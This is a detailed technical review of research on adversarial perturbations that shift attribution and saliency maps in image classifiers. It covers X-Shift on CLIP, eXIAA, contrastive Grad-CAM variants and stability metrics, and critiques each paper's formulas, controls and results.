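The perturbation that brightens the fish map usually looks like noise, but it may contain something fish-like. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that such perturbations contain features that people can't see but that help to classify ordinary pictures. To test this, the researchers built a training set in which only small adversarial perturbations connected the pictures to their labels. A network trained on it could classify ordinary pictures, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes.

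Xu and colleagues matched units (single feature maps) inside the network to concepts by checking whether the part of a picture that activates a unit overlaps with the part that people had labelled, say, "lamp". When they attacked a table lamp toward "studio couch", units for lamps in the deepest layer they examined responded less and units for sofas responded more. An attack from "airliner" to "seashore" had the same effect on units for airplanes and beaches. These are two examples, and the matching is loose, because an overlap of just over 4% was enough to count a unit as a concept detector.

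According to Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Tsipras and co-workers had seen features of the target class in perturbations against networks trained to resist attacks. Jalwana and colleagues looked for these features in ordinary networks too. They used 256 ImageNet pictures to build one perturbation that pushes many different pictures toward the same label, and repeatedly strengthened the parts that activate the network's deeper layers. For VGG-16, shapes that a person would associate with the target class gradually appeared, such as nails for the label "nail".

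These shapes are better evidence about the network than about a normal attack. Jalwana and colleagues point out that a perturbation for a single picture mostly reflects that picture's peculiarities, which is why they combined many. They also chose one of their settings because it produced clear patterns. In a longer follow-up, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made a single perturbation that causes the network to classify ostriches as German shepherds while limiting its effect on other classes. They again report features of the target class in such perturbations.

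*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also finds features that people can recognise, but emphasises those of the original object. It reports that perturbations alter the features people need to classify the picture. This fits the idea that perturbations suppress the true class at least as well as the idea that they promote the target class.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a newer explanation, in which the perturbation need not resemble the target. It starts from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. An attacker could use these overlaps to raise the fish logit through features that have little to do with fish. The main experiments use a toy model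 with known class features and vision transformers with a narrow layer that forces the classes to overlap. The researchers also studied a large vision transformer using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal activity into individual features, but they call those results preliminary.

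## Experiments that aim at another class and keep the label

The usual claim is that an attacker strengthens the evidence for a chosen wrong class and stops before the classifier predicts that class. Two published attacks come close to this. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, presents X-Shift, which pulls parts of an image toward a word the attacker chooses. The eXIAA attack by Pesce and colleagues blends features of the runner-up class into the image.

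### How CLIP produces a label and a map

X-Shift attacks CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and training pulls the vectors of a matching picture and caption together. To classify a picture, the user writes one text for each class, such as "bench" or "cat", and CLIP picks the text whose vector is most similar to the picture's. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The probability of class $c$ is

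$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and the text for class $c$. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that CLIP learns during training, about 0.01 in the published models. The ratio $s_c/\tau$ plays the role of the logit.

The CLIP models in this experiment are vision transformers. They compute a vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches and determines the label. Comparing each patch's final vector with the text "bench" gives a grid of similarities, which software enlarges into a heat map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, describe this as the most direct explanation CLIP offers, since it needs no gradients.

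The label comes from the class token, while the map comes from the final patch vectors, which don't feed into the class token. The patch similarities don't add up to the similarity of the whole picture, so the map lacks completeness and the distinction between forced and free shifts doesn't apply to it. In principle, an attacker could raise the similarity of many patches to "ground" without changing the whole picture's similarity to "ground". But the patches and the class token share all the earlier layers, so a perturbation that changes one will usually change the other somewhat.

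### What the X-Shift attacker optimises

The attacker chooses a target word $t$ and changes the picture to reduce a weighted sum of four terms. The main one is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}=-\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}s_{i,t}+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin\text{top }K}s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and the target word, $P$ is the number of patches, and the top $K$ are the patches most similar to the target word. Reducing this term makes the top patches more similar to the target word and the rest less similar. A second term penalises a loss of probability for the original label, computed from the class token. A third penalises every patch that isn't closer to the target word than to any other word by some margin. The fourth concerns how evenly the similarities are spread over the patches. After each step, the attacker keeps only a limited number of changed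 pixels and undoes the rest.

Two of the terms can conflict, because the main term lowers the target similarity of patches outside the top $K$, while the margin term raises it in any patch where another word is still ahead. The fourth term is supposed to make the map more peaked, but the printed formula is the negative of entropy, so reducing it would flatten the map. The printed update step also increases the total loss instead of reducing it. These may be errors in the paper that aren't in the code.

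In X-Shift, the attacker chooses a word, and the picture determines which patches are closest to it. Babadi and Karimipour write that the attacker can steer the map toward a chosen region, but the formula contains no region. Because a word is a class in CLIP, X-Shift tests the usual claim better than the map attacks on other classifiers do. In one example, the attacker aims for "ground", and CLIP labels the picture "bench" both before and after the attack.

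They also write that the attack requires no access to the model's parameters. However, each step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the network. This is easy to get for CLIP, whose weights are public, and harder for a private model.

### Results by dataset and model

Babadi and Karimipour tested three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet, Flickr30k (captioned photographs) and MS-COCO (photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects). The number at the end of each model's name is its patch width in pixels. They measured how much the map changed by intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number in either set. An IoU of 1 means that the top patches stayed the same. IoU is stricter than top-$k$ intersection, so the table also gives the approximate share of top patches that the two maps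 have in common.

| Dataset | Model | IoU of top patches | Approximate share of top patches kept | Cosine similarity of picture vectors | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.487 | 66% | 0.805 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 0.450 | 62% | 0.807 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 0.551 | 71% | 0.948 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-B/16 | 0.841 | 91% | 0.935 | 0.000 |
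| Flickr30k | ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 93% | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-L/14 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO | ViT-B/16 | 0.611 | 76% | 0.977 | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO | ViT-B/32 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.953 | 0.000 |
| MS-COCO | ViT-L/14 | 0.583 | 74% | 0.962 | 0.000 |

Most of the top patches stayed the same in every setting, and on Flickr30k nearly all of them did. The largest change was for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, where a little over a third of the top patches were replaced.

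Another weakness of the ImageNet results for the two smaller models is that the cosine similarity between the picture's vector before and after the attack was 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. Babadi and Karimipour call this high and conclude that the overall representation is largely unchanged, which is hard to accept with an angle that large. The MS-COCO results are better evidence that the map can change while the representation mostly stays the same, because the similarity was at least 0.95 and about a quarter of the top patches changed.

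The grid is also coarse. The paper describes it as 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, which matches patches 32 pixels wide. If $k$ were 5, replacing one top patch would lower the IoU from 1 to 0.67. The other two models should have grids of 14 by 14 and 16 by 16, so the same IoU can mean a different amount of movement for each model.

The IoU also tests less than the usual claim covers, because it compares only the positions of the top patches in the map for the target word. Those patches could move even if CLIP's evidence for "ground" didn't increase, just as the four-pixel monkey map could be reversed without losing any evidence. The IoU doesn't measure how much the map for the original label changed, so the only evidence for that change is example pictures.

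### Why tiny probability changes say little about the label

Whether a largest probability change of 0.004 is strong evidence of a stable prediction depends on how the researchers computed the probabilities. Their formula for preserving the label leaves out the temperature. Suppose there are 80 classes, one with a similarity of 0.25 to the picture and the others with 0.20. With a temperature of 0.01, the leading class has a probability of 65%. Without a temperature, it has 1.31% and each of the others has 1.25%. If another class then swapped similarities with the leading class, the label would change, but no probability would move by more than about 0.0006.

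Babadi and Karimipour's comparison with ordinary class attacks suggests that something like this happened. They ran PGD and its single-step relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), on two models, once toward a chosen class and once toward any wrong class. All eight attacks changed the label, yet the largest change in any probability ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0061 across the attacks. In five of them it was below 0.004, the figure for X-Shift on ImageNet. The class attacks were on MS-COCO, so the scales may not match exactly, but a change of 0.004 doesn't show that the label stayed the same. The main results don't include a count of changed labels.

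For X-Shift itself, the comparison records that the predicted label stayed the same in two cases, one labeled "airplane" and the other "cat", both aimed at "ground". The largest probability change was 0.0003. The table also shows the IoU for these cases.

| Attack | Budget (out of 255) | IoU, airplane (ViT-L/14) | IoU, cat (ViT-B/32) | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, chosen class | 128 | 0.18 | 0.38 | yes |
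| FGSM, any wrong class | 128 | 0.20 | 0.06 | yes |
| PGD, chosen class | 128 | 0.15 | 0.13 | yes |
| PGD, any wrong class | 128 | 0.18 | 0.06 | yes |
| X-Shift | 4 | 0.23 | 0.50 | no |

In these two cases, the ordinary attacks shifted the map more than X-Shift did, although the paper's abstract says that such attacks fail to reproduce the shift in the explanation even with much larger budgets. They did change the label, but that is their objective. A budget of 128 is half the full range of pixel values, so anyone would notice the perturbation. Running the class attacks with a budget of 4 and stopping them just before the label changed would have been a fairer comparison. It would also have tested whether X-Shift's patch terms do anything that a weak class attack doesn't.

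### What moves the map in X-Shift

To see what each term contributes, Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with some terms switched off. The IoU was 0.786 with the full objective, 0.818 with the main map term alone, and 0.724 with only the terms for the original label and the patch margin. They write that this last version barely changed the map, but its IoU shows the largest shift of the three.

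A likely reason is that the formula's main term strengthens the patches already closest to the target word, so they tend to stay ranked highest. The margin term applies to every patch and can reorder them.

The same test gives the only measurement of how similar the attacked pictures were to the target word. The similarity was 0.2406 with the full objective, 0.2405 with the map term alone and 0.2364 without the map term. The paper doesn't give the similarity for the clean picture, so we can't tell from these numbers how much evidence for the target word the attack added, if any.

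Babadi and Karimipour also tested whether perturbations built on one model change the maps of another. The table gives the IoU, so lower numbers mean larger shifts.

| Perturbation built on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Perturbations built on ViT-B/32 transferred best, while those built on ViT-L/14 worked mainly on that model. The paper reports that image embeddings kept a similarity above 0.94 when perturbations were tested on the model they were built on, but its figures include 0.76 for ViT-B/16, where the map also shifted most.

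The experiments include no random-noise control. This matters most for transfer, because any perturbation of that size could produce an IoU of 0.7 or 0.8. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise alone displaced most of the top pixels in gradient maps. Patch maps are coarser and may be steadier, but without the control we can't tell how much. The perturbations also visibly changed maps made with Score-CAM, RISE and a gradient method, but Babadi and Karimipour say these methods give diffuse maps for CLIP even on clean images.

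The clean maps are also a problem. Babadi and Karimipour call CLIP's similarity maps faithful, but Li and colleagues found that the raw maps tend to favour the background over the object, in both convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP. They trace this to attention layers that link patches with unrelated content. They also found that the map for an empty text looks much like the noise in the maps for real class names, so part of each map is unrelated to the word. X-Shift's examples use target words such as "ground" and "background". If the clean map already favours the background, shifting it in that direction is less impressive than shifting it toward "cat" in a picture without a cat.

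### Blending in the runner-up class

eXIAA makes the link to a rival class more explicit. For each image they attacked, Pesce and colleagues took the three pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the runner-up class and tried 50 combinations of blending weight and number of pixels. As in the DeepLIFT results described earlier, the attack's advantage over random noise for gradient maps and integrated gradients was larger on ViT-B16 than on ResNet-18. With a blending weight of 6% and a fifth of the runner-up's positive pixels, the gradient map changed by 84.7% on ViT-B16, against 49.2% for noise. On ResNet-18 it changed by 68.9%, against 58.3% for noise.

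At these settings, however, the attack also changed the confidence in the predicted class more than noise did, by 2.1 points against 0.7 on ViT-B16 and 3.3 against 1.3 on ResNet-18. A stronger perturbation would likely change both the map and the confidence more, so a more informative comparison uses noise strong enough to change the confidence about as much as the attack does. The pairs below come from Pesce and colleagues' full results.

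| Network and map | Attack: change in map | Attack: change in confidence (points) | Noise: change in map | Noise: change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT | 49.0% | 1.45 | 59.8% | 1.48 |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 71.5% | 3.18 | 86.2% | 3.29 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT | 109.3% | 2.41 | 118.8% | 2.44 |
| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 60.8% | 1.95 | 71.4% | 1.93 |
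| ViT-B16, gradient | 105.1% | 2.87 | 91.2% | 2.74 |

For the same effect on confidence, noise changed the map more than the attack did in four of these five pairs. The comparison favours noise in one respect, since the stronger noise may be easier to see. But it weakens the idea that features of the runner-up class are an especially good way to change a map without affecting the prediction.

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, blending in the pictures with the highest confidence in the runner-up class changed the maps more than blending in pictures ranked 95th to 100th. Like the CIFAR-10 comparison between classes, this doesn't show whether the maps shift because of evidence for the runner-up or because of strong features of any kind.

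### Why one class's map misses a rising rival

X-Shift and eXIAA don't establish what happened to the rival class. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, argue that a Grad-CAM map couldn't show this. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a single logit, so it can miss a perturbation that raises only a rival's logit, such as one that leaves the monkey logit at 10 and raises the fish logit from 4 to 9.

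Their remedy is to replace the logit in Grad-CAM with a difference:

$$\Delta^c=f_c-\beta(\text{the other logits})$$

They try three versions of $\beta$: the mean of the other logits, their maximum, and a smooth compromise between the two (the logarithm of the average of $e^{f_j}$ over the other classes). Such maps are called contrastive because they explain why the network prefers one class over others.

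The versions respond very differently when the logit of a single competing class rises. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, the monkey logit is 10, the fish logit rises from 4 to 9, and the other 998 logits are zero.

| Version of $\beta$ | $\Delta$ for monkey before | $\Delta$ for monkey after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.996 | 9.991 | 0.005 |
| Smooth compromise | 9.95 | 7.79 | 2.16 |
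| Maximum | 6 | 1 | 5 |

With the mean, fish is only one of 999 rivals, so its rise barely registers. Yet Piland and colleagues recommend the mean as the default, because it varies least and matches ordinary Grad-CAM on normal networks. On four ImageNet networks, the average squared difference between the two maps was below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some algebra shows why they match. With $C$ classes and $\bar f$ for the average of all the logits,

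$$f_c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}f_j=\frac{C}{C-1}\,\big(f_c-\bar f\big)$$

If the average logit hardly depends on the feature maps, this is the ordinary logit times a constant, and the map is the same as Grad-CAM's. The recommended version therefore misses a rise in a single competing class's logit almost as completely as Grad-CAM does. The maximum version does detect it. But the method, like Grad-CAM, discards negative values, so a region that favours fish over monkey would be dark in the monkey map instead of highlighted as evidence for fish.

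Piland and colleagues also claim that inflating a single logit has the advantage of leaving the gaps between logits unchanged. This contradicts their own argument, since raising the fish logit from 4 to 9 shrinks its gap to the monkey logit from 6 to 1.

### Retrained networks and perturbed pictures

*DiffGradCAM* tests an attack that retrains the network instead of perturbing the picture. The retrained network produces misleading maps for ordinary pictures while its accuracy stays the same. Piland and colleagues trained networks to put the Grad-CAM map around the edges of the picture. On a task with seven classes of real and fake irises, these networks reached 97.7% accuracy, against 97.2% for networks trained with maps drawn by people. They then retrained four ImageNet networks for one pass through the training data and measured how far each method's maps moved. The table gives the average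 squared difference, so lower values mean steadier maps.

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Contrastive, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Contrastive, smooth compromise | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Contrastive, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

The mean version was much steadier than Grad-CAM on three networks and slightly worse on ConvNeXt. The algebra above partly explains this. Retraining can easily move the map by adding the same function to every logit, and subtracting the average cancels that function. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick more simply by altering a network so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of its last feature maps. This changes the Grad-CAM map computed from the logits but not the one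 computed from the probabilities.

An input perturbation can't add a function to the logits, because the network is fixed. It can only use the slopes the network already has, and these results don't show that a contrastive map is steadier against it. In the earlier example, with a monkey logit of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ and a constant fish logit, the contrastive map is no steadier, because the difference between the two logits has the same kink as the monkey logit. The step that flips the ordinary map therefore flips the contrastive one too. A contrastive map can reveal that a rival class is gaining on the predicted one, but it can also change when no rival is gaining.

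### Which rivals to compare

A test of the usual claim should include the attacker's target class in the comparison. *Finer-CAM* (2025) explains the logit of one class minus the logit of a chosen reference class, with an adjustable weight on the reference. It is meant to find the details that distinguish similar classes, such as two species of bird, but a researcher could use the attacker's class as the reference.

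Explaining the probability instead of the logit makes the choice automatic. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that this produces a weighted contrastive map, and differentiating the softmax gives the weights:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}=p_c\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Each rival class is weighted by its probability, so the fish class gets more weight as its logit rises. With two classes, the factor multiplying the difference in slopes grows from 0.0025 to 0.20 when the monkey logit stays at 10 and the fish logit rises from 4 to 9. If the slopes stayed the same, the monkey map would become about 80 times stronger. A user could mistake this for more evidence of a monkey, although the network's confidence in that label has fallen.

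Comparing separate maps for two classes by eye can be unreliable. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed maps for the two most likely classes in the same picture and counted how many of the brightest 5% of pixels they shared. They tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed this lenient test on only one of four ImageNet networks, DenseNet-201, and failed there too when the map came from a different layer. The maps for monkey and fish can therefore be bright in the same places on a clean picture, and evidence could move from one class to the other without any bright area changing position.

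Williamson and colleagues propose a contrastive map that passed the test on all four networks. It removes from a class's gradient the component along the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it on ordinary images. This makes sense for explaining ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can choose any class. If a network mostly confuses monkeys with other primates, a perturbation that pushes a monkey image toward "fish" targets a class that the comparison leaves out.

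## Measurement studies: how much of the shift is real

How far an attribution map appears to move depends heavily on the measure, and the common measures can disagree about the same pair of maps. In an invented map of 100 by 100 pixels, ten neighbouring pixels in a row score 0.1 each and every other pixel scores zero. The table gives four measures for three changes to this map. Rank correlation is 1 if the pixels keep their order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and is 0 if the two maps have no nonzero pixels in common. Centre-of-mass displacement is the distance between the maps' balance points.

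| Change to the row of ten pixels | Top-10 intersection | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Centre-of-mass displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves down by 1 pixel | 0% | about 0 | 0 | 1 pixel |
| Moves down by 50 pixels | 0% | about 0 | 0 | 50 pixels |
| Left half moves up by 30 pixels, right half down by 30 | 0% | about 0 | 0 | 0 pixels |

After the one-pixel move, the map would look almost the same to a viewer, but the top-10 intersection falls from 100% to zero, as it does after a jump across half the picture. Only centre-of-mass displacement distinguishes these two cases. It does not detect the shift in the third case, where the two halves move far apart and their movements cancel.

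Rank correlation gives every pixel the same weight, including the faint ones. Suppose the other pixels have small scores, all different, instead of zeros. If the ten most important pixels swap places with the ten least important, the rank correlation is still 0.988, because 9,980 pixels keep their rank. Shuffling only the faint pixels brings the correlation close to zero, although the bright row hasn't moved. The correlation also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) includes rank correlations without absolute values as a variant. If every score in a map changed sign, the correlation would be −1 with the signs and 1 without them.

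Structural similarity compares two maps patch by patch, using average brightness, contrast and covariance (how closely the values rise and fall together). *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the score's expected absolute value is lowest when the covariance is zero, so methods with noisy maps get the lowest scores. The proof concerns a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The map should change in that test, so low similarity counts as a pass. In an attack experiment, low similarity counts as fragility, so noise can make the same method look good in one test and bad in the other.

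Two attribution maps can also look alike but differ in stability. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) treats an explanation as a set of image features and measures its stability as how often the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added. In one example, the explanations from LIME and SHAP (a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others) overlap heavily but differ greatly in stability.

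### Counting near misses as matches

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k intersection makes maps look more fragile than they are, because it treats a shift of a pixel or two as a complete loss. Their remedy is to accept near misses. Let $S$ be the original top $k$ pixels, $T$ the top $k$ after the perturbation, and $N_w(S)$ all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. They use two scores:

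$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. In the row example, both are 100% with $w=1$.

The table shows their results for integrated gradients on networks with ordinary training. The attacks and the random noise come from Ghorbani and colleagues.

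| Pictures | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $w=3$ | Noise | 31% | 85% | 85% |
| | Top-k attack | 5% | 28% | 32% |
| | Centre-of-mass attack | 9% | 40% | 21% |
| Flowers, $w=2$ | Noise | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| | Top-k attack | 18% | 41% | 51% |
| | Centre-of-mass attack | 42% | 72% | 67% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), $w=1$ | Noise | 54% | 94% | 95% |
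| | Top-k attack | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| | Centre-of-mass attack | 56% | 93% | 94% |

On Fashion-MNIST, attacks score about the same as noise once the metric accepts top pixels that moved only slightly, so most of the apparent damage was pixels moving a short distance. On ImageNet, the same change improves the noise scores much more than the attack scores, which remain low. Kamath and colleagues conclude that attributions seem fragile because the metrics are fragile. Their own ImageNet results contradict this for deliberate attacks, which still moved about 70% of the top pixels more than three pixels away.

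Kamath and colleagues prove that a wider window can never increase the measured distance between two maps, so some rise in the scores is guaranteed and isn't evidence by itself. A better reference point is the score two unrelated maps would get. Their ImageNet images have 227 by 227 pixels, and each of the 1,000 top pixels has a window of 49 pixels. If the top pixels in both maps were scattered at random, about 60% of those in the new map would fall within the window of one in the old map, compared with 2% for plain top-k intersection. The 85% score for noise is well above that 60%. The attacks score below 60%, probably because the top pixels of real maps form clumps and the attack moves the clumps elsewhere.

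The same calculation undermines their second proposal, which selects the top pixels so that no two lie within a window of each other. In one flower picture, combining this with a 5 by 5 pixel window raises the overlap from 14% to 95%. But 1,000 windows of 25 pixels add up to 25,000 pixels, and the picture has only 16,384. Spread-out windows will cover nearly all of it, so two unrelated maps would probably score almost as high.

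Near misses don't explain every shift under noise either. On a ResNet-50, counting them as matches raised recall from 38% to 79% for plain gradients, but only from 10% to 25% for layer-wise relevance propagation.

Kamath and colleagues also rewrote the top-k attack to minimise their precision score directly. To their surprise, it did less damage than the original by both measures, and they suggest that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. That seems to overstate the difficulty, because Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which makes the attribution map resemble that of an unrelated picture, already moves importance over long distances.

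### What people saw

To check the measures against human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people photographs of flowers, each with a pair of integrated gradients maps. The maps came from the original picture and from versions perturbed by noise or an attack, and the participants didn't know which was which. They could answer that both maps explained the picture well and were similar, that both explained it well but were dissimilar, that only one explained it, or that neither did.

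The researchers then counted a preference for the original map as agreement with top-k intersection, and every other answer except "neither" as agreement with their own precision score.

| Perturbation | Agree with precision score | Agree with top-k intersection | Top-k intersection | Precision, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 70.37% | 29.63% | 34% | 93% |
| Top-k attack | 81.48% | 18.52% | 8% | 52% |
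| Noise | 93.55% | 6.45% | 36% | 80% |

The way the survey answers were sorted favours the new measure. A person who answered "both explain it well, but are dissimilar" had noticed that the map changed, which is what a low top-k intersection indicates, but the answer was counted against top-k intersection. The survey therefore shows that most people found the perturbed map an acceptable explanation, not that they found it unchanged. Both measures also rank the two attack rows in the wrong order, because the pair of maps with the lower scores got the more favourable answers.

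The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but the percentages fit small groups. 70.37% and 81.48% match 19 and 22 answers out of 27, and 93.55% matches 29 out of 31. With groups of that size, the two attack rows differ by only three answers. The result for noise is more convincing, since nearly everyone accepted the perturbed map even though its top-k intersection was only 36%.

### Similar to the eye or similar to the network

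Kiourti and colleagues question the choice of images rather than the measure. Two images can look identical to a person and still be very different to the network. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies with added random noise of up to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. If the attribution maps of such copies differ, the cause could be a weak network.

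Their output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average Euclidean distance between a picture's map and the maps of pictures similar to it:

$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|I(x,y)-I(\tilde x,y)\|_2$$

Here $\tilde x$ stands for the images that are similar to $x$ under the paper's definition, which also limits the change in the predicted class's logit. Lower values mean more stable attribution maps.

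To test it, they trained two networks on each of three datasets, stopping one after one or two passes through the training data. The better and worse networks reached accuracies of 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays (normal, pneumonia and Covid-19). They reasoned that a measure of the attribution method should rank the methods in the same order on both networks.

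OSR did so on all three datasets, but an older measure, sensitivity, did not. Sensitivity compares a picture's attribution map with the maps of nearby training pictures that have the same predicted label. It ranked integrated gradients as the least robust method on the good CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most robust on the bad one. Guided backpropagation went from third place on the good X-ray network to last on the bad one.

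This is evidence that OSR depends less on the quality of training, but the ranking could also be stable because the formula doesn't adjust for differences in the size of methods' scores. A method whose scores are ten times smaller gets an OSR ten times lower without being any steadier. Size can't be the whole explanation, because sensitivity uses the same distance and its ranking changed. Still, steadiness alone is a poor reason to prefer a method. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, meaning its scores were the worst guide to how the logit changes when pixels are removed.

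The way they generate similar pictures is the weakest part of the design. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. For each picture they train a new GAN on about 1,500 copies of it, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 3 minutes for an X-ray. An extra penalty is supposed to keep the logit within the tolerance $\delta$:

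$$\mathcal{L}_y=\begin{cases}|f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)-\delta| & \text{if } f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)<\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The printed formula gives the generator a reason to lower the logit by at least the tolerance, although the aim is to keep the change within it. With an original logit of 10 and a tolerance of 5, a generated picture with a logit of 10 gets a penalty of 5, one with a logit of 7 gets a penalty of 2, and one with a logit of 5 or below gets none. The code may differ from the formula, since the paper reports that the generated pictures stay within the tolerance.

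A tolerance of 5 is also very loose. It would allow the monkey logit to drop from 10 to 5, and Kiourti and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the pictures declines as the logits move apart. Nothing ensures that the GAN's pictures represent all the similar pictures. Its generator learns from copies of a single picture, and training it again might produce a different set.

The OSR paper is presented as the first to define similar inputs by what the model treats as similar, but an earlier measure already used the model's outputs. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) divides the percentage change in the attribution map by the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its output. Using the percentage change makes it possible to compare methods whose scores differ greatly in size. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*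 (2026) describes the output version as using the logits. If it includes all of them, it would also register changes in the other classes, which OSR ignores.

### Whether the method or the network is at fault

Even when the shift is real and large, as it is for the ImageNet attacks, researchers disagree about what it reveals. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) call the robustness of saliency maps a myth. They write that nobody should trust a network's identification of a tumour on an MRI scan if it rests on "fragile interpretation methods".

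Ghorbani and colleagues had already rejected this reading of their experiment, because they consider the gradient map correct both before and after the perturbation. They attribute the difference between the maps to the network, so they suggest changing the network, for example by limiting its nonlinearity, or changing how it receives its input.

Chang and Lipson's description of the attack fits the second view better. They write that the network classifies a monarch butterfly as a monarch because of the leaves in the background, not the pattern on its wings. If that were true, the attribution map would be accurate and the fault would lie in the network, but if the network still relied on the wings, the map would be misleading.

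The earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) shows that both sides can be right. Its gradient shifts entirely from x₁ to x₂ between the points (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00), and is correct at each. Yet at both points, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1.00 to 0. The gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes, but it misleads a user who wants to know which inputs the output depends on.

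Covering parts of the picture would help show whether a real network's behaviour changed along with its attribution map. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, the map of a trailer truck moved to the cloud above it. A researcher could cover the cloud and the truck separately, in both the original and the perturbed picture, and record the truck logit each time. If covering the cloud lowers the logit much more after the perturbation than before, the network's behaviour has changed and the map's shift reflects that change. If only covering the truck lowers the logit, both before and after, the map misleads anyone who reads it as the reason for the label.

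Tests of how well a map reflects a network can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent from one map to the next, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. A result for one truck would mean little, so the test would need many pictures and more than one way of covering a region.

The logit can also stay high for a different reason than before. Zhang and McMillan built maps to maximize their score on insertion, a test that adds pixels in order of importance and records the network's response. They then identified the channels (feature maps) that supported the prediction on the original picture by switching off channels one at a time until the probability fell below half its starting value. With these channels switched off throughout the test, the maps kept about 79% to 82% of their score, so the network was reaching the same answer through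 other channels.

Although they designed this test for a different problem, it could be adapted to map attacks. A researcher would find the channels that support "trailer truck" in the original picture and switch them off while the network processes the perturbed one. If the network loses the label, as it did with the original, it is probably still using the same channels, and the map moved because the local slope changed. If it keeps the label, the perturbation has changed how the network reaches its answer, which supports Ghorbani and colleagues. The researcher would also need to switch off random channels as a control, because switching off enough channels in any network will eventually destroy the prediction.

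An attribution method whose maps stay stable under attack is evidence against less stable methods, such as the gradient, only if its maps also change when the network does. Otherwise, the maps may be stable because they barely depend on the network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that, for a picture of the digit zero, most methods produced similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels, which could only guess.

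## Repair experiments: does smoothing or retraining hold the map still?

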